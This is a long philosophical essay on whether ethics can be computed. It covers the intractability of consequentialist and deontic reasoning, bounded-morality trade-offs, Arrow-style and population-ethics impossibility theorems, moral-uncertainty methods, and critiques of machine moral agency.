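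Having less computing power can even lead players to behave better in some games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose they know that they will play exactly a hundred rounds. Betrayal is the best choice in the last round, so neither player loses anything by betraying in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can become stable if the players have too little memory to count to the final round. In other games, the same limits could keep players stuck in a bad arrangement.

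A machine might instead reason about its duties in deontic logic, which adds symbols for "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that" to ordinary logic. In the most common approach, something is obligatory if it is true in every morally acceptable possible world. Checking a formula against one given model is fast. To find out whether one duty follows from others, however, we must check that a formula holds in every model, which is PSPACE-complete for several basic logics of this type. The problem becomes EXPTIME-complete if the logic can also describe the results of programs and sequences of actions, and a logic of what agents "see to" is undecidable. Governatori and colleagues designed a tractable deontic logic that allows exceptions, but it can express only obligations and permissions about single facts or their negations, so it can't state a duty to either visit your father or phone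 him.

These results undermine the common view that deontology requires less computation than consequentialism. Stenseke concludes that this view is often false, and that the computation required depends on which rules a theory contains. Checking an act against a list of forbidden acts takes little computation, but a rule that requires the agent to consider everyone's response to everyone else may take as much as predicting consequences, because following it includes predicting consequences.

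### Whether perfect moral machines are impossible

Stenseke infers from this that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is almost certainly right if a perfect machine has to find the best answer to every problem in these classes, of any size, in a reasonable time. But that is a very demanding standard, and knowing that a machine fails it gives us little idea how well the machine would do on the problems it actually faced.

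Apart from the undecidable problems, every problem on the list has an algorithm that always gives the right answer. Hardness results rule out a method that stays fast as the problems grow without limit, but they don't imply that any particular case is hard. Choosing among the charity's thirty projects is a case of an NP-hard problem, yet an ordinary computer can try every combination.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst cases of each size. The translation from quarrels to aid projects shows that *some* sets of projects are very hard to choose from if quarrels can form any pattern, but not that a charity will ever meet such a set. Real quarrels tend to run between a few families or factions, and real projects mostly affect their neighbours. Kidney exchange is another NP-hard problem that programs regularly solve. But a moral machine might meet more hard cases than a random sample would suggest,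 because people may give it the problems they couldn't solve themselves.

Most of the results also assume that P differs from NP, which nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set an unreleased model to work in September 2026 on all six Millennium Prize problems then open, including P versus NP. The model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, but the announcement contained none for P versus NP.

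If P equaled NP, there would be a polynomial-time method for choosing aid projects that interact in pairs, though it might take *n*<sup>100</sup> steps, too many to be useful. Some of Stenseke's results would still hold. EXPTIME-complete problems are provably intractable whether or not P equals NP, and undecidable problems would remain undecidable. A director whose projects can interact in any way would still have to check every combination, because the argument for this does not depend on P and NP being different. We would still not know whether PSPACE-complete problems such as planning are tractable.

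### Good enough answers and easier cases

One way to deal with an intractable problem is to accept an answer close to the best. How close a fast method can get varies enormously, even among NP-hard problems. Suppose the aid projects don't interact but have different costs, and the charity has a fixed budget. Choosing the best set is NP-hard, but a well-known method always achieves at least 99 per cent of the greatest possible benefit, in about 2.7 million simple steps for thirty projects and eight times as many for sixty. If projects can clash in arbitrary patterns, no fast method can guarantee even one per cent of the greatest possible benefit for every number of projects, unless P equals NP.

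Stenseke considers approximation but concentrates on exact solutions, partly because the theories require the best option and partly because someone would have to justify how far from the best is acceptable. If the best option is worth 100, it's not obvious that an approximation worth 50 is morally good enough. If the best plan saves 10,000 lives, even a plan within one per cent of it may let another hundred people die.

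Exact calculation is often less useful than it seems, because its inputs are uncertain. If the charity's estimates of the benefits could be wrong by twenty per cent, the combination with the highest calculated benefit is probably not the one that would do the most good. The director would do better to spend her time improving the estimates than looking for the last one per cent. Approximation suits deontology less well. A plan that complies with 99 duties but breaks the duty not to kill is not close to permissible.

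The other main strategy is to find out what makes the hard cases hard and check whether the case at hand has that feature. Suppose the thirty projects are in villages along a river, and each affects only the next village downstream. The director can work down the river, keeping two totals at each village, the best result so far if she funds the project there and the best if she doesn't. Each new total requires comparing two earlier ones, so the whole choice takes about 120 sums instead of a billion. There is also a fast method for any pattern of interactions if there is no budget limit and projects interact only in pairs and only help each other.

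Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if the work grows explosively only with some feature of the input that may stay small. For aid projects and Bayesian networks, one such feature is treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a simple branching tree. The amount of work grows exponentially with the treewidth but only in proportion to the number of projects. Computing a plan for a thousand villages along a river is therefore feasible, but it may not be for a hundred projects that all affect one another.

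Stenseke points out that the world may not satisfy the restriction. If the director assumes that only neighbouring villages affect each other, but a dam upstream affects all of them, she will get an exact answer to the wrong problem. She can at least check this assumption by studying the river. When a machine stops after a fixed time on an unrestricted problem, there is no such assumption to check, and its answer may come with no indication of how bad it is.

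### Two jobs for a moral theory

Consequentialists can reply, without needing better algorithms, by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which is an account of what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. "The right act is the one with the best outcome" may be true as a criterion even if calculating outcomes is a bad way to choose. Stenseke acknowledges this in a note, citing a 1971 paper by Bales, and lists Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick among those who offered their principle as a standard rather than a strict procedure.

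The distinction is familiar from chess, where the best move in a position is whichever one leads to the best result against perfect play. Players usually can't work that out, so good players rely on rules of thumb and look a few moves ahead, but nobody concludes from this that the definition is mistaken.

A consequentialist can then recommend whatever decision procedure has the best results. This may be a short list of rules, and it may not mention consequences. Derek Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should believe some other theory instead. Such a theory can be consistent, just as it is consistent to tell an insomniac that the way to fall asleep is to stop trying.

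A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to choose the procedure. Finding the one with the best results may be harder than the problem the procedure was supposed to avoid, since it requires predicting how a procedure would perform in every situation. Agents can still compare a few candidates on past cases, and they need to do this only occasionally, but they may not find the best one available. Stenseke calls trust in inherited rules and intuitions "optimistic conservatism". A rule that has survived for centuries has presumably worked well enough, but there may be a better one that nobody has tried.

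The distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure protects consequentialism from the objection that it is false because nobody can follow it, but it does not help compute ethics in the general case. If the criterion is intractable, every fast procedure will sometimes give the wrong answer by that criterion.

### The Moral Tractability Thesis

Stenseke thinks moral theories should take more account of these limits. According to the Moral Tractability Thesis, moral behaviour, problem-solving and thought are all constrained by tractability, given some reasonable model of how people think. It extends a thesis from cognitive science that any correct account of a mental ability must describe something a brain could compute with realistic resources.

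As a claim about psychology, the thesis helps to rule out theories. For example, if minds are computers of a familiar kind, people can't judge blame by exact inference over all Bayesian networks. They might do so for small networks or ones with low treewidth, and experimenters could test whether people's judgements get worse as treewidth increases. The assumption about minds is substantial, though, and Stenseke admits that the implications for human morality are speculative.

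The thesis is also normative. If a moral theory is meant to guide action, the problems it poses should be tractable for the agents who follow it. Stenseke suggests also using tractability to assess blame, by asking whether someone who acted badly had the time, memory and information to work out what to do. A dispatcher who sends one of two ambulances to the wrong address has less excuse than one who fails to find the best routes for forty ambulances.

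The normative side resembles the principle that "ought" implies "can", which is usually associated with Kant. We can turn that principle into an argument against demanding theories:

1. If you ought to do something, you can do it.
2. You can't do what would require solving an intractable problem.
3. So it's false that you ought to do it.

The argument relies on an ambiguity in "can". Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can physically turn the dial to the right numbers, but can't open the safe at will. Similarly, the charity's director can tick the boxes for the best combination of projects, but can't find out which boxes they are. If "can" means only that the act is within her physical power, the second premise is false. If it means that she can work out what to do and then do it, the first premise amounts to "ought implies can find out". Anyone who thinks the right act depends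 on the facts, whether or not the agent can discover them, will reject that premise.

Tractability is also a property of types of problem with no limit on size, whereas obligations apply to particular people in particular situations. The director's thirty projects are a single problem of fixed size, so the technical term "intractable" does not apply to it. What matters is whether she can solve it by Friday with the computer she has. The thesis is more plausible when stated in those terms, as a limit on what we can reasonably demand of people or blame them for. It then needs complexity classes only as a rough guide to which demands will become unreasonable as situations grow.

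### Breadth, depth and moral regret

A more recent proposal, *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026), addresses how to allocate a fixed amount of computation. It represents a moral situation as an interaction graph, in which each point is a morally relevant individual or group and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first directly affects the second. An agent's actions change the condition of some individuals, and the effects then spread along the arrows step by step.

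The agent has to decide how much detail to include and how far ahead to look. The breadth of its representation is the number of points plus the number of arrows. Its depth is the number of steps over which it traces the effects. Suppose ten people live in a care home and all influence one another. Each person has an arrow to each of the other nine, so the breadth is 10 + 90 = 100. If the agent instead groups the residents into two wings of five and treats each wing as one point, there are four arrows, one in each direction between the wings and one from each wing to itself for the influences inside it. The breadth falls to 2 + 4 = 6.

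The agent can use the computation it saves to look further ahead. Kanwal and colleagues use a simple model in which thinking requires *αb* + *βbH*<sup>*p*</sup> units of computation, where *b* is the breadth, *H* is the depth, and *α*, *β* and *p* are constants, with *p* at least 1. If all the constants equal 1, this is *b*(1 + *H*), and an agent with a budget of 600 can follow ten separate residents for 5 steps or two wings for 99. If *p* is 2, with the other constants still at 1, it can follow the residents for 2 whole steps or the wings for 9. The model leaves out the work of searching through possible courses of action, which may grow exponentially, so the real trade-off could be much harsher.

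Merging people also has a moral downside, because the agent must then treat everyone in a group alike. Suppose a vaccine would benefit nine of the ten residents by 1 unit each, but the tenth is allergic and would lose 20. Ignoring any further effects, the best policy is to vaccinate the nine, for a total of 9. An agent that sees only two wings can't do this, so its best option is to vaccinate the wing without the allergic resident, for a total of 5. Kanwal and colleagues define moral regret as the true value of the best possible action minus the true value of the one the limited agent chooses. Here it is 4, and looking further ahead won't reduce it.

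Their example is about moderating an online community. Two extremists influence two moderates through a fifth user, the connector. The moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which spreads. The moderator wants as little polarisation and disagreement as possible, so all the scores are negative and those nearer zero are better. Looking 2 steps ahead, sanctioning all three seems better, at −0.088 against −0.297 for sanctioning the extremists alone. Looking 10 steps ahead, it seems worse, at −0.715 against −0.581, because the connector's resentment reaches everybody. Over the indefinite future the scores are −0.955 and −0.634, so a moderator who looks only 2 steps ahead has a regret of about 0.32. A moderator who treats the connector and the extremists as one group has the same regret however far ahead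 they look, because they can't sanction the extremists alone.

Kanwal and colleagues describe the traditional moral theories as ways of allocating limited computation. Utilitarians consider many people in moderate depth. Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably object to an act, consider a few people in great depth. Deontologists save effort by excluding some actions from the start. In virtue ethics, the agent relies on learned habits and hardly looks ahead. On this account, two people with the same values may disagree because one has thought about more people and the other has thought further ahead. This plausibly explains some disagreements, and we could test it by giving both people more time and information to see whether they converge.

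It is much less plausible as an account of the theories themselves, and Kanwal and colleagues concede that their descriptions are caricatures. A deontologist who refuses to kill one person to save five would still refuse if she had unlimited computation and knew exactly what would happen, so saving time is not her reason.

The same problem affects regret, which measures how far an agent falls short of an ideal that somebody must first specify. Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for any particular moral values, and they assume the agent already knows the correct measure of welfare and how its actions will affect everyone. But their ideal is to maximise a sum of welfare over time, in which each time step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Someone who thinks keeping a promise matters apart from its effects would have to include that in the measure of welfare, and might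 reasonably deny that it belongs there.

Even people who accept the general form of the ideal have to choose the numbers. In the moderation example, each step counts for 90 per cent of the previous one. If the future counted for little enough, sanctioning all three users would be better than sanctioning the extremists alone, because its benefits come sooner. The short-sighted moderator would then have made the better choice, and the far-sighted one would have the regret. A computer can work out the regret for any fraction, but the calculation doesn't determine which fraction we should use.

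## Whether there is a single answer to compute

Computing moral verdicts, like calculating moral regret, requires first specifying an ideal. A program that sorts numbers has a clear target because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is, but ethics may not provide one. Moral claims may not state facts, or they may be too vague to settle every case. The principles people find most convincing may contradict each other.

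### What a moral program would be computing

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, argue that the answer affects what engineers can hope for from a machine that makes moral judgements. According to moral realists, there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, so a machine might discover some that people have missed. Frank and Klincewicz compare such a machine to a microscope. The machine might, for example, lack people's tendency to care less about each victim as the number of victims grows.

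We couldn't easily tell whether the microscope was working. We would have to compare its results with our other values and judgements, and where they conflicted, it would be unclear which to trust. Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, think the worst case is that moral facts exist, the machine gets them wrong, and people follow its advice.

Anti-realists deny that there are mind-independent moral facts. On their view, a machine can only simulate what people do when they make moral judgements, as a weather model simulates the weather. Klincewicz and Frank also compare such a machine to an automated food critic, whose sophisticated opinions are still matters of taste. They doubt it is worth building, because it would probably preserve the values of its own place and time and persuade people only of what they already believed.

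This underestimates how useful such a machine could be, because people often don't know what their own values imply. Klincewicz and Frank themselves describe an experiment about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. Participants preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the same choice was described as letting 400 die or taking a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, they preferred the gamble. No function from outcomes to verdicts fits both answers, and a machine can detect this inconsistency whether or not there are moral facts.

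What a program would compute also depends on the kind of anti-realism. Error theorists think that all claims that something is right or wrong are false, so on their view a program that answered "false" to every such claim would always be correct, but it would be useless. Relativists think a moral claim is true or false only relative to a society, so the program would need the society as an extra input. The question may then have a definite answer, but if the old man grew up in one society and his daughter in another, somebody has to decide which society to use.

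Non-cognitivists think that "Stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and is neither true nor false. A program could still work out which attitudes people have and whether they conflict, but reasoning with moral sentences is harder to explain. Someone who doesn't disapprove of stealing can still say "If stealing is wrong, then stealing bread is wrong", so "wrong" doesn't seem to express disapproval in that sentence. A program that combined that sentence with "Stealing is wrong" to conclude that stealing bread is wrong would apparently be using "wrong" in two senses. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem, and non-cognitivists have made several attempts to solve it.

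Frank and Klincewicz suggest that the easiest machine to build would be one whose moral judgements work like beliefs but don't have to motivate it or match any moral reality. They acknowledge that a view of morality isn't correct just because a machine based on it is easy to build.

A program needs a definite function from situations to verdicts, and neither moral realism nor anti-realism guarantees that there is one or rules it out. There is a definite fact about what the speed limit on a given road is, which a program can look up, even though speed limits are a human invention. And a realist can think that the moral facts leave some pairs of options unranked.

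### Whether morality can be made precise

One reason to expect gaps in morality is that moral intuitions evolved to help people cooperate in small groups. Many pressures shaped them, some conflicting, and nothing made them form a consistent theory or cover choices nobody had faced. For example, most people think that killing a child is terrible and that not having a child is fine. Many also think that human extinction would be terrible even if it happened because people stopped having children. It is hard to find a simple principle that explains all three judgements. We could say that not having children is fine unless the whole species is at stake, but the point at which that exception began would be arbitrary.

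Many moral concepts are also vague. Suppose a care robot should follow an old man's wishes as long as he can make his own decisions, and a memory test scores him out of 30. At 29 he clearly can and at 3 he clearly can't, but nothing in the concept of being able to make your own decisions puts the cut-off at 17 rather than 18. The robot could answer "unclear" for every score from 12 to 22, but that would give it two arbitrary cut-offs instead of one, though it would still be right about the clear cases.

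Some anti-realists hope to fill the gaps by asking what a person would conclude after long, well-informed reflection. But the conclusion may depend on which arguments the person hears first and whom they talk to, and nothing makes one course of reflection authoritative.

A realist can fairly reply that limits on our intuitions are not limits on the moral facts, just as our intuitions about motion don't limit physics. But the facts would then be harder to find, since we test moral theories largely against our intuitions. The argument is stronger against anti-realists, who have nothing beyond people's attitudes to fill the gaps with.

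The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram gives other reasons in an interview with Joe Walker, quoted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*. Walker suggests that computational irreducibility makes it impossible to define "alignment" mathematically, where alignment is roughly what it would take for AI systems to behave as we want. Computational irreducibility is Wolfram's term for the fact that some processes can't be predicted any faster than by running them. Wolfram agrees that no such definition exists. He points out that people have many faults, so we may not want AI systems to be like them, and that people and cultures differ in what they aspire to be, so human aspirations don't give a single standard either.

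Wolfram adds that scientists can study one part of a system and ignore the rest, but that ethics doesn't divide up this way. Even choosing between three giraffes and eighteen llamas on a trolley track would involve the religious beliefs of people who live near giraffes and the supply chain for llama wool.

None of this shows that a definition is impossible. Irreducibility makes it hard to predict whether an action will achieve a goal, as with the engineer's railway software, but the goal may still be well defined. People with different aspirations wouldn't all accept the same definition, but each might still have one. One reader answers the objection about dividing ethics up with the example of speaking in a loud voice, on a Monday, in a public library, where you are giving a talk without a microphone. The library makes the loud voice seem wrong, the talk makes it fine again, and you can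 see this without considering the rest of the world. The reader thinks we need only add Kant's rules to such facts, which is much more optimistic than the example warrants.

Wolfram still wants a formal framework, perhaps a couple of hundred principles like "An AI must always have an owner", from which people could choose individually. Another reader objects that Wolfram has just condemned frameworks of this kind. But this framework only has to make clear what people are choosing; it doesn't have to establish which principles are right. The principles people choose may still conflict.

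### Combining several principles

Suppose the care robot has three equally important principles. The old man's daughter asks how he is, and the robot can say nothing, tell her about his illness, or falsely say he is lonely so that she visits him. The principles rank these options differently.

| Principle | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | say nothing | make up a story | tell her |
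| Welfare | make up a story | tell her | say nothing |
| Honesty | tell her | say nothing | make up a story |

If the robot ranks its options by a majority of its principles, saying nothing is better than the story, the story is better than telling her, and telling her is better than saying nothing. Whichever option it picks, another ranks higher under two of its three principles.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not specific to majority voting. Arrow's theorem is about combining the preferences of a finite number of people, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that it also applies to criteria if suitable versions of its conditions hold. For moral principles, they would be:

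- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for every combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every principle ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no principle whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall comparison of two options depends only on how the principles rank those two.

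If there are more than two options, no method satisfies all five conditions.

The conflict is easiest to see if we also require the method to treat all three principles alike and all three options alike. Independence then forces it to resolve every two-to-one split in the same way. If the majority always wins, we get the cycle above, and if the minority always wins, we get it in reverse. The only other possibility is that every such split is a tie. This fails when all three principles rank saying nothing above the story, but one ranks telling her first, one second and one last. The principles then split two to one between telling her and each of the other options, so telling her ties with both, and those two must tie with each other. That tie violates the Pareto condition, which requires saying nothing to rank above the story because every principle ranks it higher. Arrow proved that the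 conditions still clash if the method may favour some principles over others, as long as none is a dictator.

One way to avoid a cycle is to drop independence. The Borda count gives each option three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. In the robot's case, every option gets six points. Suppose we decide that saying nothing ranks above telling her on honesty. Saying nothing then has seven points and the story still has six, so saying nothing now beats the story instead of tying with it, although the order of those two is unchanged under every principle.

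Susan Hurley denied that the theorem applies to moral principles. People can change their preferences, but a moral principle ranks given options in only one way, so a method for weighing principles doesn't have to handle every combination of rankings. This is a good reply for any single decision, but a general procedure has to make many, and in some of them the principles' rankings may combine into a cycle. However, the procedure can consider what the options are as well as how they rank. For example, it could give confidentiality more weight for a serious illness than for a cold, though somebody would still have to work out the weights.

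Cycles can also disappear when the options differ along a single scale. Suppose that instead of making up a story, the robot can tell the daughter that her father is ill but not how seriously. Confidentiality favours telling her less and honesty favours telling her more, while welfare ranks the partial answer first, the full truth second and silence last. A majority now ranks the partial answer above each of the others, and the full truth above silence. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle when the number of rankings is odd and each ranking puts one point on the scale first and places options lower the further they are from it on either side.

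Another way out is to use grades, which contain more information than rankings. Suppose saying nothing is graded "excellent" for confidentiality, "terrible" for welfare and "acceptable" for honesty. The story is graded "acceptable", "excellent" and "terrible" in the same order, and telling her is graded "poor", "good" and "excellent". If options are ranked by their middle grade, telling her comes first with "good", and the other two tie at "acceptable". This method satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. But it relies on "good" meaning the same for honesty as for welfare, and if the grading standards can differ greatly, a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

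### Populations of different sizes

Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed group of people. In population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, principles can conflict even if we measure everyone's welfare on the same scale.

Suppose ten million people have excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100, where 0 is the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Adding 990 million people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each, without affecting anyone else, seems unable to make things worse. This claim is known as the Mere Addition Principle. A population of a billion people who all have a welfare of 2 seems better than this mixed population, because it has the same number of people, a higher average welfare (2 instead of 1.99) and perfect equality. But if both judgments are right, a billion lives barely worth living are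 better than ten million excellent ones.

Derek Parfit called this sort of result the Repugnant Conclusion. It means that for any population of people with excellent lives, however large, there is a better one in which everybody's life is barely worth living.

Many philosophers respond by giving up the Mere Addition Principle. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, shows that this isn't enough. The theorem covers every complete ranking of possible populations that depends only on people's welfare, and proves that none of them meets all of these conditions:

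1. **Dominance:** if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
2. **Addition:** if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those who already exist, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
3. **Minimal non-extreme priority:** for some number *n*, adding *n* people with excellent lives and one whose life is slightly bad is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with lives barely worth living.
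4. The ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.
5. It avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones, when neither affects anyone else.
6. It avoids the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, that an equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

Each of the usual theories avoids some of the problems by accepting another:

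| How the theory ranks populations | A result it implies | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | A billion people at 2 are better than ten million at 100 | 4 |
| Average welfare | If one person exists at 100, adding one at −1 is better than adding two at 1 | 5 |
| Total of each person's welfare minus 5 | Adding one person at −1 is better than adding ten at 4 | 5 |
| Full weight for the best-off person, half for the next, a quarter for the next, and so on | Two people at 14 and 4 are better than two at 10 | 6 |
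| Welfare of the worst-off person | A million and one people at 1 are better than a million at 100 and one at −1 | 3 |

The theorem leaves open whether population ethics has a right answer. It shows that if there is a complete ranking of this kind, at least one of the six conditions is false, but not which one. A program can easily apply any theory in the table, and a computer can check a proof like Arrhenius's. But no complete ranking based on welfare fits all six conditions, which is a problem for anyone who defines the target as whatever fits our convictions.

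Commenting on Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* (2021), the economist Dean Spears recommends dropping the assumption that a satisfactory theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Without that requirement, the problem can be solved, because ranking by total welfare meets the other five conditions. In practice, the choice of theory may not always matter. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* considers the possibility that, given the facts about climate change, every theory recommends the same policy.

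### Conditional answers and partial rankings

A program can answer the question "Given this theory, is this act permitted?" without determining which moral theory is true, so two people who disagree about the theory can both use it. This works for relativists, for Wolfram's menu and for the table of population theories. It doesn't solve the general case, because the user has to supply the theory, and that may be the hardest part. The program should also be able to report when a theory contradicts itself.

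Another possibility is to return a set of permissible acts instead of a single right one. For example, the robot could rule out an option only if every principle ranks some other option above it. If it could also post the old man's diagnosis online with false details, all three principles would rank that last, and the robot would rule it out. But it would still permit the other three options, so this approach may leave most of the hard choices open.

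A partial ranking lets a program treat two options as incomparable, which is different from a tie. If two options tie, a slight improvement to one makes it better than the other, but if they are incomparable, it may not. Arrhenius acknowledges that the theorem's proof fails if some populations are incomparable, but doubts that this is a good way to avoid its conclusion. Someone who thinks only welfare matters, and that we can compare different people's welfare, has no obvious reason to call a billion barely good lives incomparable with ten million excellent ones. Incomparability is more plausible if something besides welfare, such as liberty, also matters.

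Partial rankings can also cause problems when a program makes a sequence of choices. Suppose a charity plans to build a clinic with ten beds and considers a school incomparable with a clinic of either nine or ten beds. It may permissibly switch from the ten-bed clinic to the school, and then from the school to a nine-bed clinic, which is worse than its original plan. To prevent this, the program has to keep track of the options it has already turned down.

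### Weighing theories by credence

People who are unsure which moral theory is true still have to act. One proposal is to give each theory a credence, a probability that it is true, and use these credences to choose. Suppose you have 60% credence in a theory that puts the family first and 40% in one that puts the patient first. Telling the daughter about her father's illness would be somewhat better than not telling her on the first theory, but a serious wrong on the second.

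| Theory | Credence | Tell her | Keep the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family first | 60% | +10 | 0 |
| Patient first | 40% | −30 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −6 | 0 |

The numbers measure choiceworthiness, which is how strongly a theory supports an act. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, you multiply each theory's number for an act by your credence in that theory, add up the results, and pick the act with the highest total. Telling her scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so by this rule you should keep the secret. If you follow the majority of your credence, you should tell her, because 60% of it favours telling. But following the majority ignores how much is at stake on each theory. It can also bring back the cycle, for example if you have one-third credence in each of three theories that rank the options as confidentiality, welfare and honesty do.

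Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids these problems, but it requires a common scale for the theories. If the second theory's −30 were −10 on that scale, telling her would score +2 and you should tell her. The recommendation changes at −15, and neither theory determines how to convert its numbers into the other's. We could rescale the theories so that their numbers are equally spread out. But if we do this using only the two options above, the gap between the options is the same size in both theories, so we always follow the theory with the higher credence. Using more options avoids this, but then the answer can depend on which options we include.

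Very large numbers cause another problem. If you have one-in-a-million credence in a theory on which telling her scores −100 million, that theory contributes −100 to the total, which outweighs everything else in the table.

Both methods also change the question to what you should do given your credences. If you are confident in a false theory, following them may lead you to do something wrong.

### Planning under several theories

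In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) built a planner that follows several theories at once without using credences. Each theory evaluates outcomes in its own way, for example with a number for welfare or a yes or no for whether anyone broke the law. The people responsible for the system can rank some theories above others or leave them equal.

The planner chooses between plans by a method that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection. It considers each plan in hindsight, from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome counts against the plan if, according to some theory, another plan could have led to a better outcome and was the better choice in advance. The planner adds up the probabilities of these outcomes for each theory and picks the plan with the lowest total. For example, a company can make a beauty product or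 research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. Making the beauty product is certain to lead to an outcome that counts against it, because the company missed a chance to save lives. If the research fails, that outcome doesn't count against it, because the risk was worth taking. The totals are therefore 1 for the beauty product and 0 for the research.

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a case from the philosophical literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before his next delivery in 200 minutes. His neighbour Carla has some, but taking it would be stealing and would put her at risk. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. When the two theories ranked equally, the planner had Hal steal the insulin, with a total of 0.109. When Carla's welfare came first, he stayed at home. Adding a third theory of equal rank that forbids stealing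 raised the total to 0.237, but Hal still stole the insulin. When the third theory allowed stealing with compensation, the total was 0.147. However, that test also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's, so the compensation may not explain all of the drop.

The problem had 286 combinations of situation and time, and each test took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory required to grow exponentially, because the planner has to compare all the ways each plan could turn out. They recommend the planner for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

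The planner doesn't need an exchange rate between theories of equal rank, because it ignores how much worse an outcome is. The disadvantage is that a 30% chance of a trivial regret can count for more than a 20% chance of a terrible one. The total can also depend on how we divide up the theories. If we entered the same theory twice under different names, its objections would count double.

### The target written as code

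June Ku has tried to define the target itself. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* presents a computer program that would take a complete physical model of the world and the adult human brains in it, and work out what people ought to value. Ku assumes unlimited computation because the aim is to state the target exactly and leave the rest to engineers.

A later outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, describes the steps. For each brain, the program looks for the decision-making algorithm that best explains its activity, favouring one that is coherent, rational and simple. It then simulates every way the person could develop. It combines the values of these future selves, giving more weight to those that are likely, are still recognisably the same person, and better satisfy the person's own standards for deciding what to value. Finally, it combines the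 results for everybody into a single ranking of outcomes.

One reader objected that the result of the final step can depend on how the program describes outcomes. If everyone agrees that two outcomes are really the same and the program merges them, the compromise between people's rankings may change. This resembles the Borda count, where the comparison of two options can depend on a third. The reader also pointed out that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether a middling outcome is better than a fifty-fifty chance of the best or the worst. Ku accepted the criticism and planned to have the program rank gambles as well as outcomes.

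The program could never run as written. One part is uncomputable because it uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, but Ku says a finite approximation could replace it. Ku thinks a computer could in principle run everything else, though the number of steps might grow far faster than exponentially. In *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, Ku replies that a practical system would use approximations, but that it needs an accurate concept of what it is approximating. This is again the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure, and it is a good answer to the objection that the program would need too much computation.

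Ku's program doesn't answer the objection about indeterminacy. It has to distinguish changes that follow from a person's own standards from "distortions", such as noise and bias, and another reader pointed out that one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku defines a distortion as any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own standards, which is clear but doesn't determine the weights for likelihood, identity and rationality. Ku's code does give a mathematical definition of an ethical target, which Wolfram thought impossible. But the same code with different weights would give a different target, and running it wouldn't show which target was right.

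## Whether a right answer without understanding counts as moral reasoning

Suppose we agree on which answers are right and someone builds a program that always gives them. Some critics would still deny that the program does ethics, because they think moral reasoning takes more than right answers. Their objection might apply to a machine as a moral agent, which acts and is responsible for what it does, to a machine as an adviser, or to any theory that computes verdicts for people to use. Their arguments are much stronger against machines as agents than against the theory.

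### Adam's app

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. If Adam tells them to stop, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack left no instructions. He is a utilitarian philosopher who has argued throughout his career for the greatest good of the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. A friend mentions an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists to give the advice a panel of experts would give. Adam follows its advice and sleeps well.

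Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. Yet there seems to be nothing wrong with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, or with Charles, who lets an engineer at a reliable garage diagnose his car. Sparrow's argument for treating Adam differently draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita:

1. A moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person. Anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but nobody can take Adam's decision from him, and if he comes to think it was wrong, the remorse will be his.
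2. The force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it.
3. A machine has no life of the right kind, and no face or body that could show whether it is serious.
4. So a machine has no moral authority as an adviser. And since we can't make sense of its feeling remorse, nothing it decides is a moral decision *for it*.

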